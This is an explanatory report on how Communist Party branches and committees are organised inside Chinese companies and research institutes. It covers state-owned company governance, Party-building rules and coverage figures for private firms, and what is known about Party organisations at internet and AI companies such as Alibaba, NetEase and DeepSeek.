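# Party committees and political authority in Chinese AI companies and institutes

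## How the Communist Party is organised inside a workplace

Private companies and government-founded research institutes develop most of China's artificial intelligence. The ruling Communist Party of China has organisations of its members inside both, as it does in factories, schools, hospitals and government offices. These Party organisations range from a branch of three people to a full committee with its own departments. Their powers depend heavily on the kind of workplace. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses every major decision before the board does, while a Party organisation in a private company has much less formal power.

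The basic text is the Party constitution, revised in 2022 and available in English from China Daily (2023). It is separate from the constitution of the Chinese state and binds only the Party's members and organisations, not companies. A company therefore has no duty under state law to follow Party rules on how to run itself unless its owners write those rules into its charter, as Scott Livingston explains in *The New Challenge of Communist Corporate Governance*, a 2021 brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington.

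### Branch, committee and secretary

Under Article 30 of the Party constitution, any company, research institute, school or social organisation with three or more full members must have a Party organisation. New recruits spend a year on probation and do not count. The usual starting unit is the Party branch, where members meet, study documents and admit recruits. The Central Committee's regulation on branches normally caps a branch at 50 members (中共中央, 2019).

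The type of Party organisation above the branch depends on the number of Party members. The Central Committee issued detailed rules for state-owned companies in December 2019, which CSIS's *中共中央印发了《中国共产党国有企业基层组织工作条例(试行)》* reproduces in Chinese and English. A company with 50 to 100 Party members forms a general branch. One with 100 or more forms a Party committee, normally of five to nine people, with one secretary and one or two deputies. A company with fewer members can also form a committee if the Party organisation above it agrees that the work requires one. Companies that the central leadership manages directly generally have a Party group instead, which is a leading body exempt from the usual Party elections. Another Central Committee regulation, 中共中央 (2019), requires the group to obey the Party body that approved its creation.

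When a state-owned company assembles a temporary research and development team, a higher-level Party organisation may approve a temporary Party organisation inside it and, if it does, also names the leaders. The team can therefore have its own Party leadership from the start, without an election.

The Party secretary heads the organisation and has primary responsibility for "Party building", the Party's term for recruiting, training and disciplining members. In a state-owned company the secretary is generally also chairman of the board, and the general manager, if a Party member, is deputy secretary. Superiors review the secretary's Party work and count the result when assessing the same person as a company leader. Livingston noted for CSIS that in private companies, the branch rules call for a secretary who "generally" comes from management. This brings the Party into management, but it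 also puts a manager who depends on the owner in charge of the Party branch.

A secretary may not settle a major issue alone. Under Article 17 the organisation must vote, and if the two sides are nearly equal in number it should postpone the decision, investigate further and vote again, except in an emergency. It may also refer the dispute to a higher Party organisation.

Every Party organisation must obey the level above it. Members or their committee elect a secretary, but the higher level must approve the result, and between congresses it can transfer or appoint the person in charge. Lower organisations report on their work and ask for instructions. If one of them thinks an order doesn't suit its circumstances, it may ask for a revision. If the higher level insists, the lower one must comply and not disagree publicly, though it may still report the matter one level further up. Article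 15 bars higher bodies from intervening in matters that belong to lower ones "except in exceptional circumstances", which gives them considerable discretion to intervene. Only the Central Committee can decide major national policy.

### The state-owned company as the reference case

Party authority over a business is strongest in a state-owned company. Article 33 of the Party constitution gives the Party committee there a "leadership role" and the task of deciding major issues. The 2012 version, revised in 2017, gave the Party organisation a weaker role as a "political core" that supervised how the company carried out policy. *Corporate Governance with Chinese Characteristics* (Beck and Brødsgaard, 2022) describes this change, using Party documents and interviews with managers and officials.

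The Party's oldest means of control is cadre management, under which the level above chooses and removes the leaders of state bodies. SASAC, a government commission, holds the state's shares in the largest central companies, but the Party's Central Organisation Department chose the chairman and general manager in 51 of the 96 central groups that Beck and Brødsgaard counted. SASAC and its own Party organisation filled the posts below them and the top posts in the remaining groups. Local Party departments and local SASAC offices do the same for companies owned by provinces and cities. A chairman whose next job depends on the Organisation Department has good reason to anticipate what it wants, even if no one sends an order.

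Most of these chairmen are also Party secretary. By the end of 2017, about 90 percent of the leaders of the core central companies held both posts, up from about 20 percent under the previous leadership, when the secretary was more often the general manager. At the oil group CNPC in October 2019, six of the eight members of the Party group also held top management jobs.

The Party's other means of influence is prior deliberation, the rule that the Party committee discusses major matters before the board or the managers decide them. Chinese officials call these matters "three majors, one big": major decisions, senior appointments, major projects and large payments. State bodies must decide them collectively. A large payment is any sum above the limit that a company's leaders may move on their own, and the limit varies from company to company. Under the 2019 rules, in the CSIS translation,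 major matters include steps to carry out central decisions and national strategy, the company's own development plans, its organisational structure, and questions of principle and direction in large investments. State-owned companies must write the procedure into their charters, and since July 2024 national company law has also recognised the Party organisation's leadership role in these companies.

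Suppose a state-owned group wants to spend several billion yuan on a computing centre. The steps in this hypothetical case follow the 2019 rules and what officials at CECEP, a central state-owned group in energy conservation, told Beck and Brødsgaard. Managers would presumably draft the proposal and check it against the company's list of major matters and its spending limit. At CECEP, operational matters outside the list go straight to the board, but a purchase of this size would not.

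The Party committee meets first to consider whether the centre fits central policy and whether the company should be in this line of work. Each member gives a view, and the committee then arrives at a single opinion. CECEP officials said the secretary "does not have the final say". If the committee opposes the project, the project most likely goes back to the managers or is dropped.

If the committee supports a proposal, the board considers it. The board's chairman has just led the committee's discussion, and any other committee members on the board have a duty to carry out the committee's decision. External directors do not have that duty, and they hold a majority on the standard board that all 96 central groups had adopted by mid-2019. CECEP officials said these directors have an important say on whether a major project makes commercial sense. A board could therefore in principle vote down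 a proposal the committee had backed, although Beck and Brødsgaard describe the board's role in major matters as formal approval.

The managers then build the centre. The general manager has already taken part in the committee's discussion as deputy Party secretary. At CECEP, a Party inspection office checks that managers carry out decisions, and a discipline office investigates corruption.

Scholars disagree about how much control this gives the Party. Zeng (2024), in *Corporate Governance in China*, drew on 41 interviews with company lawyers, outside lawyers and entrepreneurs, and calls the Party organisation the de facto highest decision-making body in state-owned companies. Beck and Brødsgaard also conclude that the newer rules give the Party committee ultimate authority. Their CECEP interviewees gave a milder account, in which the committee sets direction, works somewhat like a supervisory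 department and leaves daily management alone. These interviews cover only one state-owned group, whose officials have reasons to describe the committee's role that way. But the legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng also argued in 2015 that the Party-state controls these companies less than people assume, because insiders run large pyramids of subsidiaries that are hard to supervise from the top. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a committee can have the final say on whether to build a computing centre without helping to decide what runs on it from day to day.

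### The three legal forms of Chinese AI organisations

The organisations that build AI in China are mostly private companies, public institutions and private non-enterprise units. Many of the institutes are also labelled "new-type R&D institutions", research bodies with government backing and looser rules on staffing and pay than older state institutes. An institute's legal registration is a better guide to who is in charge than this label, because the science ministry's guidance, 科技部's *关于促进新型研发机构发展的指导意见* (2019), allows such a body to register as a private non-enterprise unit, a public institution or a company. The city of Xiamen repeated these options, with AI among the target fields, in 厦门市科学技术局's *厦门市新型研发机构管理办法* (2025). Public institutions are state-founded by definition, so the introduction to the English translation of the 2019 guidance, *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development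 of New-Style Research and Development Institutions*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, oversimplifies when it describes new-type institutions as not state-run.

In a private company, the owners choose the head. Zeng explains that controlling shareholders can fill most board seats, including the chair, and remove directors who disobey them. Under Article 33, the Party organisation has a supporting role. It carries out Party policy, guides and oversees the company's observance of the law, leads the trade union and promotes the "healthy development" of the business. The clause for private companies does not give it the power to decide major issues, but owners can grant it more power through the company's charter, and some have. Livingston advised judging each company on its own evidence, because the presence of a Party organisation does not prove that the Party controls the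 company.

A public institution is a state-founded non-profit body, the usual form of a Chinese research institute. Under cadre management, the founding government body or the Party committee above it normally chooses the institution's head. Under Article 33, the Party organisation's role depends on whether the director works under the leadership of a Party committee. If so, the committee has a leading role and decides major issues, though it must let the director use the powers of the post in full. If the director is simply in charge, the Party organisation plays a "key role", which does not include the power to decide major issues. Public institutes with identical registrations can therefore differ in who makes their largest decisions.

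The private non-enterprise unit is a non-profit body that registers with the civil affairs authorities and is formally outside the state. Its founders, usually acting through a council, appoint the director. Article 33 classes its Party organisation with those of social organisations and gives it a supporting role. It spreads and carries out Party policy, manages its members and leads the trade union. Despite the name "private", a founder may be a government. Under the ministry's 2019 guidance, the founder of a new-type institution is responsible for it and may close it. A city government that founds and funds such an institute therefore has strong control over it, even if the Party branch has almost none.

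### Five choices in an AI laboratory

Decision authority is the power to make a choice that others in the organisation must carry out. Most descriptions of Party influence fail to distinguish it from the weaker right to advise. Five choices matter most in an AI laboratory, and different people can have authority over each. The 2019 list of major matters for state-owned companies has no entry for AI models, so we can only infer where each choice would fall in such a company.

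- **Setting the goal.** Someone decides what the laboratory is trying to build, for instance a commercial assistant or a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. This is company strategy, and the Party committee would discuss it first.
- **Allocating computing power.** Someone divides a limited stock of chips among teams and projects. Buying the chips would usually be a major matter because of the price. Sharing them out afterwards looks like ordinary management.
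- **Approving a training run.** Training a large model can occupy much of a laboratory's computing power for weeks. Whether a run would go to the Party committee probably depends on its cost, since nothing on the list turns on how capable the model might become.
- **Approving a release.** Someone decides whether outsiders may use the model or download it. The closest entries on the list are social stability and social responsibility, and a committee could read either one broadly or narrowly.
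- **Stopping work on safety grounds.** Someone can halt a run or withdraw a model because it looks dangerous. The list does cover "safety in production", but that phrase grew up around industrial accidents, and extending it to a model's behaviour would take a decision by somebody senior.

The difference between authority and advice is clearest in decisions to stop work. An engineer has decision authority over a training run if refusing to continue halts it, but not if he or she can only report a danger. Party membership adds little to an engineer's power to stop a run. Under Article 4 of the Party constitution, a member who disagrees with a Party decision may state a reservation and take it as high as the Central Committee, but must resolutely carry out the decision while it remains in force.

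## How Party organisations spread through private companies

Private companies were the hardest workplaces for the Party to organise, because no Party department appoints their managers and many founders had no link to the Party. Private firms disappeared in the 1950s and returned after market reforms began in 1978. Party members who left state jobs for private firms often lost touch with their old branch. In 1999, about 20,000 Party members in Shenzhen, 14 percent of the city's total, had no contact with the Party.

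The Central Organisation Department, which keeps track of Party members, at first mainly wanted to bring those working in private companies back into a branch. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, appears to have been the first private company with a full Party committee. City officials found an oversized and irregular Party branch there in 1996 and took until April 2000 to turn it into a committee. Party organisations have since spread to most large private companies, under rules that give them many duties and very few powers.

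### The rules from 1994 to 2023

China's first Company Law took effect in July 1994 but added little on Party organisations in companies, whose activities it left to the Party constitution. The three-member rule also comes from the Party constitution, although CSIS traces it to this law. *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (von Carnap, 2025) dates the legal duty to a 2005 amendment. The amended law provides for Party organisations in companies and requires the company to supply the "necessary conditions" for their activities. In practice, these include office space and time for meetings during working hours.

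In 2002, between those two versions of the law, the Party changed its own rules to invite private entrepreneurs to join and to define for the first time what a Party organisation in a private company should do. Owners can choose whether to become members, but the Party doesn't need their consent to form an organisation among their employees. Officials enforced these rules only lightly for another decade.

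Enforcement became serious in 2012, when the Central Organisation Department issued an opinion on "non-public" enterprises, the Party's term for most companies that the state neither owns nor controls. The opinion called Party organisations the Party's "fighting bastion" in these companies and, by CSIS's count, contained twenty provisions for strengthening them. Most of their listed duties were mild, such as explaining policy, keeping employees united and promoting a good company culture. The bigger change was outside the companies, where local authorities had to set up special agencies to spread Party organisations. Companies were also supposed to seek guidance from local Party leaders on important management decisions. Such guidance is advisory, but a company that depends on local officials for permits may not feel free to ignore it.

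In 2014 the Department, the finance ministry and the tax administration decided that companies should cover the costs of their Party organisations as a management expense. The common benchmark is 1 percent of a company's total wage bill, including the pay of staff outside the Party. Some localities ask for 0.5 percent, and one set a ceiling of 2 percent.

In 2016 the Department issued a notice restating the goal as "dual coverage", meaning that both Party organisations and Party work should cover every company, including those with too few Party members for their own branch. Small companies can share a joint branch, an arrangement that Party members in a Shanghai office building pioneered in 1999. The need to repeat the goal after four years suggests that local officials had made slower progress than the Department wanted.

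The Central Committee's 2018 regulation on Party branches has two articles on private companies. Article 10 mostly repeats the duties in the Party constitution and adds "building an advanced enterprise culture". Article 24 sets the rule that branch secretaries should generally come from management. Neither article gives the branch power over business decisions.

In September 2020 the Party issued an opinion telling its United Front departments, which manage relations with influential people and groups outside the Party, to "guide" private companies towards a "modern enterprise system with Chinese characteristics". Until then officials had used almost the same phrase for state-owned companies, where it meant writing the Party committee into the charter and having it discuss major decisions before they were made. CSIS therefore read the opinion as the start of an attempt to extend that model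 to private companies.

Ye Qing, a vice-chairman of the official chamber of commerce for private companies, the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, went further. He wanted Party organisations to have a clear role in running private companies. According to The Nation's *What’s Left of Communism in China?*, he interpreted the new guidelines as giving the Party control of personnel. If companies had adopted this, a Party secretary in a private AI laboratory could presumably have blocked the appointment of a chief scientist or head of safety. The Nation also attributes to the guidelines themselves a principle of Party "decision-making power over human resources". The passages that CSIS quotes are weaker, with only a request that companies "explore" the new system.

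Ye's proposal did not become national law. The two main statutes passed since then, the revised Company Law and the Private Economy Promotion Law, give Party organisations in private companies no power over appointments. The Party can still have a say in hiring where company and Party posts overlap, as at the internet company NetEase and the electronics maker CVTE, whose heads of human resources sit on the Party committee. The central Party and government offices were still using the slogan in May 2025, when they issued an opinion on the "modern enterprise system with Chinese characteristics" that covers private as well as state-owned companies.

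The Party created a Central Social Work Department in March 2023 and made it responsible for coordinating Party building in private companies, industry associations and the gig economy. This gave Party organisations in private companies a specialised department at the top of the hierarchy, but did not change what those organisations may decide inside a company.

### What the revised Company Law changed

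The current Company Law has been in force since July 2024. *From Party Policy to Law* (Zeng 2026) claims in the opening sentence of its abstract that this law gave the Party's grassroots branches leadership roles and "major decision-making authority" for the first time. The article is about state-owned companies and cites Articles 18 and 170 of the law, although that sentence, read alone, appears to cover every company in China.

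Article 18 applies to all companies and keeps the 2005 rule. Under this rule, companies have Party organisations as the Party constitution provides, and they supply the conditions these organisations need to carry out Party activities. The article does not cover leadership, business decisions or appointments, so the revision did not change who makes decisions in a private AI company.

Article 170 applies only to state-funded companies, which the law defines as those the state wholly owns or controls. In these companies the Party organisation plays a leadership role, "studies and discusses" major operating and management matters, and supports the company's own bodies in using their legal powers. The article does not itself give the Party organisation the power to decide major issues. That power comes from Article 33 of the Party constitution, to which Article 170 refers, and from the companies'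 charters. Zeng may well be right about practice, but the statute gives the Party organisation less power than the abstract suggests.

A golden share (a small state holding with special rights) does not by itself bring a private company under Article 170, because the state does not control the company through its shareholding. Where Article 170 does apply, Zeng points to a gap in accountability. Some Party committee members, such as full-time deputy secretaries, hold no post in the company, so directors' legal duties do not apply to them. Minority shareholders who object to a committee decision have no legal way to challenge it.

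The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 2025, is China's first national statute devoted to private business. It requires private companies and the people who run them to support the Party's leadership, and it gives Party organisations in these companies a role of "political guidance" in the healthy development of the business. That wording raises the Party organisation's standing but does not give its secretary a board vote or a veto.

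Non-profits face stricter Party-building rules than companies. Between 1994 and 2025, central Party and state bodies issued 24 documents specifically on Party building outside the state sector. Eighteen concern only social organisations, a group that includes private non-enterprise units, and five concern only companies. Since 2016, the civil affairs ministry has refused to register non-profits that do not submit their Party-building documents. Under a 2018 rule, a non-profit that should have a Party organisation but fails to form one first receives a warning label, and after two years it can lose all government contracts and subsidies. The market regulator, which registers companies, sets no such condition. An AI institute registered as a non-profit therefore has a stronger legal reason to keep up its Party work than an AI company does.

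### What the coverage figures count

Official figures show rapid growth, but they do not all measure the same thing.

| Year | Figure | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 6% had a Party organisation | Private firms |
| 2010 | 21% had a Party organisation | Private firms |
| 2013 | 58.4% had a Party organisation | Private firms |
| 2017 | 73% had a Party organisation | Private firms |
| 2020 | 92% had a Party organisation | The 500 largest private firms |
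| 2018 | 5% named the Party in their charter | Listed private firms |
| 2022 | Almost 50% named the Party in their charter | Listed private firms |

The 73 percent must be a share of a total that leaves out most small businesses. Almost 1.6 million private companies had a Party organisation in 2018. If that was roughly 73 percent of the total, officials were counting a little over two million companies, yet the market regulator had 55.2 million private enterprises registered in May 2024. In Shandong, a province of some 100 million people, officials reported in 2017 that the Party-building instructors they send out to set up and strengthen Party organisations dealt with 83,409 firms, or 79 percent of all private firms. That implies only about 106,000 private firms in the province.

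The figures also count companies that share a branch. In Shandong, joint branches account for about half of the companies that officials set out to cover. A company whose two Party members meet others from their office block once a month can therefore count as covered, just like one with its own committee and full-time staff. If officials began to count joint branches more generously, that may also explain part of the very fast rise between 2010 and 2013.

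At the end of 2025, enterprises had 1.692 million Party organisations, according to the latest official count, which the Organisation Department of the CCP Central Committee published in its annual membership bulletin on 30 June 2026. This total combines state-owned and private companies, and the bulletin gives no coverage rate for either. It puts coverage above 99.9 percent in villages, townships and urban neighbourhoods, but for enterprises, public institutions and social organisations it reports only that the Party has "basically" formed organisations wherever it should.

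This is a count of organisations, and a large company can have hundreds of them. Von Carnap reports that Alibaba, the e-commerce group, had 200 in 2018, with more than 7,000 members. He also puts the number of Party organisations in private companies at 1.6 million in 2023. That matches the official total for all enterprises, including state-owned ones, so the number in private companies must have been lower.

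Von Carnap cites expert estimates that close to 100 percent of companies in the technology industry have at least one Party organisation. This is plausible for well-known companies, because a company with three Party members must form an organisation, and a large employer can hardly avoid having three. The Party had 101.3 million members at the end of 2025, about one person in fourteen, so a company that hired a thousand people at random would have around 70. The estimates do not measure whether the Party controls the industry, which is a much broader question.

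Technology companies also recruit from universities, where the Party finds many of its new members. Students made up 39 percent of the people it admitted in 2025. A start-up with 20 engineers may still have fewer than three Party members. An estimate based on famous companies is a poor guide to start-ups, and it does not show what the Party organisation does in any company.

Charter amendments are better evidence of formal power because they can make Party rules binding on the company. Almost half of the private companies listed on mainland exchanges had added the Party to their charters by 2022. About 82 percent of those companies used the standard text, which repeats the Company Law and gives the Party organisation no new authority. The other 18 percent, or roughly 9 percent of all listed private companies, gave it wider powers.

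Among companies that amended their charters, those in finance and property were the most likely to go beyond the standard text, at 33 percent and 27 percent, compared with less than 8 percent in commerce. In the city of Taizhou, 39 listed companies had changed their charters by August 2018, and CSIS cites a local newspaper report that the changes included giving the Party organisation a part in deciding major issues. These figures do not cover AI companies that are unlisted or listed only abroad. NetEase, which is listed in New York and Hong Kong, has no Party clause in its charter.

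### Why owners agree

Few owners seem to have wanted a Party organisation at the start. In one prefecture of Hebei province, Party organisers targeted 360 private companies. Only nine owners took the initiative, and the organisers had to persuade the rest. They had strong leverage, because companies without a Party presence could not get government approvals and new ones could not complete their registration. Most entrepreneurs in the prefecture were highly critical of the policy. This evidence comes from a single prefecture and cannot represent the whole country, but it is hard to reconcile with official accounts in which businesses welcome the Party as an engine of growth.

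Officials elsewhere have used less formal pressure. They can repeatedly inspect a company's licences and tax records, fine it for supposed fire safety violations or press its landlord not to renew the lease. A local official recalled that Wal-Mart resisted until his colleagues found ways to harass it. The same official could not get Trust-Mart, a Taiwanese-owned supermarket chain, to comply even after the city fined it over illegal parking and untidy stalls. In the port city of Dalian, Party organisers got into a reluctant Japanese company by sending members to apply for jobs there.

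Harassing companies is risky for officials. A company that moves away takes jobs and tax revenue with it, and an open fight can damage a local leader's career. Officials therefore tend to harass only companies that openly refuse to set up a Party organisation, especially when the central authorities have set a deadline for coverage. Many owners avoid confrontation by claiming that they employ no Party members.

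Owners can also benefit from agreeing. A Party organisation can make it easier to get bank loans, permits and contracts with state-owned companies. In Anhui province, officials gave managers Party posts and offered their companies better services. Lion TCR, a Singapore-based biotechnology company, formed a Party committee at official request when it opened a branch in Guangzhou in 2016. A local government fund later joined a financing round in which the company raised 440 million yuan. The timing does not prove that the committee helped to secure the money, but refusing to form one could have made the company less attractive to a government investor.

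The protection that a Party branch gives a company is hard to measure. The Haoyuan Group is a family business in Guangdong that runs a large resort. According to its management, the Party branch organises study sessions and has no influence over commercial decisions. The branch helps the founder show loyalty and stay on good terms with local officials, which provides some political protection for very little loss of control.

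Several statistical studies have found that private companies with Party organisations innovate more, perform better and give more to charity. But large and well-connected companies are also the most likely to form Party organisations, so these correlations cannot show that the organisations caused the differences.

### Why many organisations do little

A local official can meet a coverage target by registering a branch, even if the branch does nothing. Branch members have full-time jobs, often know little about Party procedure and may leave the company within a year or two. Their employer controls their pay and promotion, while the Party organisation above them may have hundreds of other branches to supervise. Lion TCR's chief executive said its Party committee served a "symbolic function". None of the top managers sat on the committee, and it had no branches under it.

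Family ownership weakens the Party's hold further. In Shanghai's Jiading district, one company with 38 employees had four Party members. Three of them were investors, and the secretary was the principal owner's elder brother. Nobody in that branch had much reason to put the Party's wishes before the family's. To prevent this kind of problem, the cities of Wenzhou and Ningbo refused to approve a Party organisation if more than half its members belonged to one family. Officials can also place the organisation outside the company or put employees of several companies in one joint branch, so that no single owner employs all its members.

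Party organisations also depend on companies for money. In Weihai, a coastal city in Shandong, 47 percent of the Party organisations in private companies got all their funds from the company, and another 32 percent got a large part. Most companies had no fixed arrangement and paid when asked. A Party secretary who has to ask the owner for each payment is in a weak position to oppose the owner on other matters.

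The Party has tried to discipline its weaker members and branches. A campaign that began in 2015 removed members who held religious beliefs or neglected their Party duties, and it hit private companies especially hard. In Shandong, officials closed 15 percent of all Party organisations in the private sector in 2016. Even so, Party coverage of private companies in the province was 77 percent a year later.

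Even a branch that rarely meets gives the Party a list of members inside the company and a secretary officials can call. According to Party handbooks, members should be ready for special assignments, and local authorities called on company Party organisations during the coronavirus outbreak. But distributing masks or collecting donations seldom brings employees into conflict with their employer. An order to change what the company builds would test the branch's authority much more, because the owner could refuse.

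## What Party committees do in technology and AI companies

Very few outsiders have seen how a Party committee works inside a Chinese technology company. The best account is a 2026 study of four private companies in Guangdong province, published in the *Journal of Current Chinese Affairs*. Two of them, NetEase and CVTE, are large technology companies. The Party organisations at the other two, Lion TCR and the Haoyuan Group, have little influence on the business.

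The interviews took place in one province in September 2023 and were not recorded, so there is no transcript to check. Managers have some reason to play down the Party's influence when talking to academics and to exaggerate it when talking to officials. None of the four companies is among China's leading developers of large AI models. The study is still more useful than most writing on the subject because it covers who sits on the committee and what it does.

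### NetEase and CVTE

NetEase and CVTE both have a full Party committee with branches under it. In each company, the Party secretary also holds a management post. The head of human resources sits on the committee, but no board member does.

NetEase and CVTE therefore lack the overlapping membership that lets a Party committee influence board decisions in a state-owned company. Their committees can reach the board only through managers, who answer to the board and can be fired for displeasing it.

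Under a document the Central Organisation Department issued in 2000, the Party members in a private company elect the leaders of its Party committee. If the "conditions" for an election, which the document did not define, are not ready, the Party organisation above the committee can send or designate someone instead. Owners do not formally choose the leaders, but in practice they have a good deal of influence, because they decide who becomes a manager and the committee's secretary is usually a manager.

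The most concrete task in the study is a content patrol at NetEase during Party congresses, which are held every five years to renew the Party's leadership. The patrol presumably looks for posts and comments that could embarrass the leadership at a sensitive time. It affects what NetEase's users see, which is very different from deciding what the company builds.

Overlap between Party and company posts is common elsewhere. According to the same study, 58.4 percent of listed private companies have a member of the Party organisation on the board, the supervisory board or the management team. (The official coverage rate for private companies in 2013 was also 58.4 percent, but it measures something different.) The study's figure is an upper limit on how many of these companies have a direct personal link between the Party organisation and the top of the business. It doesn't show whether the Party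 organisation influences management or the reverse, because a chief engineer who joined the Party as a student and later joined the committee counts the same as a Party secretary whom local officials pushed into management.

### Party-building in internet companies

The Party has paid more attention to internet companies than to most other private businesses, because they control what hundreds of millions of people read and watch. Many of China's large AI developers grew out of this industry. *“Informal Regulation” of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building* (Ma 2024) is the fullest study of the Party's role in it. Ma uses "informal regulation" to mean pressure that Party bodies put on companies directly, without going through a ministry or a published rule. Companies can, at least in theory, contest a regulator's decision through formal channels, but they have no such channel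 when a Party body urges them to set up a branch or promote a particular employee.

Ma looked for Party organisations in each company on the official list of China's top 100 internet companies in 2020. After removing 11 state-owned companies, she found one in 76 of the remaining 89, or 85 percent. Three quarters of the 76 had set up their first Party organisation in 2013 or later, after Xi Jinping became Party leader. The news and entertainment company Sohu, for example, opened in 1998 but had no Party organisation until 2014.

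Most of the 13 companies without a known Party organisation supply services to other businesses, such as data centres, logistics or verification codes by text message, and hardly any publish content for the public. The gaming company Kunlun Tech is an exception, but it earned about 70 percent of its revenue abroad. All of the 30 highest-ranked companies had a Party organisation, and so did nearly all of the small companies near the bottom of the list. Ma concludes that a company's type of business predicts whether it has a Party organisation better than its size does, so a small gaming company is more likely to have one than a larger data centre company.

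These findings depend on what companies and news sites choose to publish. Only 18 of the 100 companies mentioned Party-building on their websites, so Ma looked elsewhere for the other 82. She cautions that missing information does not prove that a company has no Party organisation.

Local authorities have also set up Party committees for the internet sector, which promote Party-building in the private internet companies in their areas. By 2021 every province and nearly 80 percent of prefectural cities had one. Ma knows of no equivalent in textiles, cars or petroleum. Each committee's head also directs the local cyberspace administration, which regulates online content, and is deputy director of the local propaganda department. A company's Party secretary therefore reports to a committee whose head can also investigate the company's website.

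Information moves up this structure more easily than decisions move down. The secretary tells local Party officials about employees' opinions and grievances, and about the company's difficulties, such as trouble with hiring or unfair competition. The officials decide whether to raise a problem with the company. They can also help solve it, which gives the company a reason to cooperate. The secretary could in principle report an engineer's worry about a dangerous model in the same way, although there is no recorded case of this.

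The Party's 2012 opinion on private companies suggested that they invite the Party secretary to important meetings, but it gave Party organisations no power to decide daily management. An official survey from 2021 covered 722 internet companies that cyberspace administrations had classed as important. All of them had a Party organisation, and in 76.7 percent the Party secretary was also a senior manager, who would attend many of the important meetings without an invitation.

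### Appointments and content

Ma argues that Party organisations in internet companies have gained power since 2012, above all over appointments and content. A company's board normally names the general manager, who then names other senior staff, and the Party organisation can recommend members for these posts. To support her claim about appointments, Ma gives figures on how many senior people belong to the Party, but this is weak evidence. At the online gaming company 37 Interactive Entertainment, 46 percent of senior managers were Party members. At 66wz.com, a news portal in Wenzhou, 59.3 percent of people in core editorial and technical posts were members in April 2018.

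Those figures are far above the Party's share of the population, but they can't show that a Party organisation recommended anyone, because ambitious people have their own reasons to join the Party. The portal is also a poor example of a private company, because the *Wenzhou Daily* newspaper owns it.

The Party sometimes tries to recruit a company's existing managers, which would give it a member at the top of the company without changing who runs it. Lin Tingfeng, co-founder and chief editor of the online reading company Yuewen, was not a Party member when the company opened in March 2015. Seven months later, Yuewen formed a Party organisation, which made recruiting him one of its priorities.

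The evidence that Party committees play a role in content moderation is stronger. Users had organised several online campaigns that embarrassed officials on Sina Weibo, China's largest microblogging platform. In 2015 the company set up a Party committee under pressure from Party bodies in Beijing, and it placed Party members in jobs as content moderators. The Party expects its members to remove harmful posts more energetically than other employees would.

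Even so, Weibo's case does not separate the committee's influence from the regulators'. Moderators at any Chinese platform have to follow the censorship rules, whether or not they are Party members, and the propaganda authorities send content providers instructions every day. Measuring what the committee added would require comparing Weibo's moderation before and after 2015 with that of a similar platform that had no committee. Ma doesn't make that comparison, and such a platform would be hard to find.

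### Ten AI companies

The evidence is much thinner for AI developers. The table covers ten of the best known. "Open" means that the evidence doesn't settle the question either way.

| Company | Party organisation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Documented | Branch since 2000 and about 200 Party organisations by 2018 |
| Baidu | Documented | Branch since 2005, which became a committee in 2011 |
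| Tencent | Documented | Ma found one in each of the 30 highest-ranked internet companies |
| ByteDance | Documented | Same finding as for Tencent |
| iFlytek | Very likely | Mainland stock market rules require one |
| Zhipu | Open | The same rules would apply after a planned mainland listing |
| DeepSeek | Open | Only other contacts with officials are on record |
| Moonshot | Open | No direct evidence |
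| MiniMax | Open | No direct evidence |
| SenseTime | Open | No direct evidence |

This evidence does not include the name or company post of the Party secretary at any of the ten companies, or any record of a Party organisation taking part in a decision about a model. The secretary at each of the four large internet companies is probably a senior manager, but this is an inference from the industry-wide figure of 76.7 percent in the official survey.

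Even basic facts about the large companies are uncertain. Ma puts Alibaba's Party membership at 3,300 in 2018, while von Carnap gives more than 7,000 for the same year. One figure may cover the main company and the other the whole group, but neither author explains the difference. With either number, the Party organisation could have members on most engineering teams, but the figures don't show what it asks them to do there.

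The entries for iFlytek and Zhipu depend on a corporate governance code that China's securities regulator issued in September 2018. According to CNAS (2019), a research centre in Washington, the code requires companies listed in mainland China to establish a Party organisation and give it the "necessary conditions" for its work. iFlytek, a speech recognition company, is listed in Shenzhen. Zhipu is listed in Hong Kong and in June 2026 proposed a second listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to DoNews' *智谱AI*. If that listing goes ahead, Zhipu will have to have a Party organisation. The code does not cover SenseTime, which is listed in Hong Kong. It also does not give Party organisations a say in a company's research.

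DeepSeek shows that a company can have substantial political contact without a Party organisation playing a visible role. On 20 January 2025 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke at a meeting where Premier Li Qiang collected views on the government's annual work report, according to the Hangzhou municipal government's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’* reports that DeepSeek's Beijing arm was one of thirty main drafters of a national plan for data security standards in 2023, and that the government twice recognised an affiliate of High-Flyer, Liang's investment company, as a "high-tech enterprise". Since June 2026 a state fund has been the only outside investor with a vote in DeepSeek, according to CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*.

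These contacts go through the founder, the shareholders and the company's technical staff. A premier who can invite the founder to a meeting does not need a branch secretary to pass on a message. A Party organisation at DeepSeek, if there is one, may therefore matter less than it would at a company whose owner seldom meets officials.

In February 2025 the Party secretary of Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, met with local technology companies. Alibaba Cloud and the robot maker Unitree attended, but DeepSeek did not. Trivium China's *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025) says DeepSeek more likely declined an invitation than never received one. If the analysts' guess is right, the company felt safe enough to refuse a provincial Party leader less than a month after its founder had met the premier. Refusing would be riskier for a start-up without that kind of access.

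The three-member rule is a better guide to whether a start-up has a Party organisation than the absence of a web page about one. Moonshot and MiniMax must each form a Party organisation if they employ three full Party members, which is likely for a company that recruits hundreds of graduates from leading universities. But Ma found that companies with three members do not always comply. Some lack a suitable secretary, and some employees never transfer their Party membership to their new workplace. Officials have seldom punished companies that do not comply.

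AI companies also have reasons not to advertise a Party organisation. The Swedish Defence Research Agency (2025) says that Chinese companies expanding abroad face greater tension between Party influence and global business norms. A developer that sells access to its models in Europe gains nothing there by publishing photographs of its employees studying Party documents. Publicity about Party-building therefore probably reflects where a company's customers are more than the Party's power inside it.

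### A lever of control or a signal of loyalty

Some scholars and journalists see Party organisations as a means for the Party to control private companies. Others see the same organisations mainly as a way for owners to show loyalty, while managers keep control of them.

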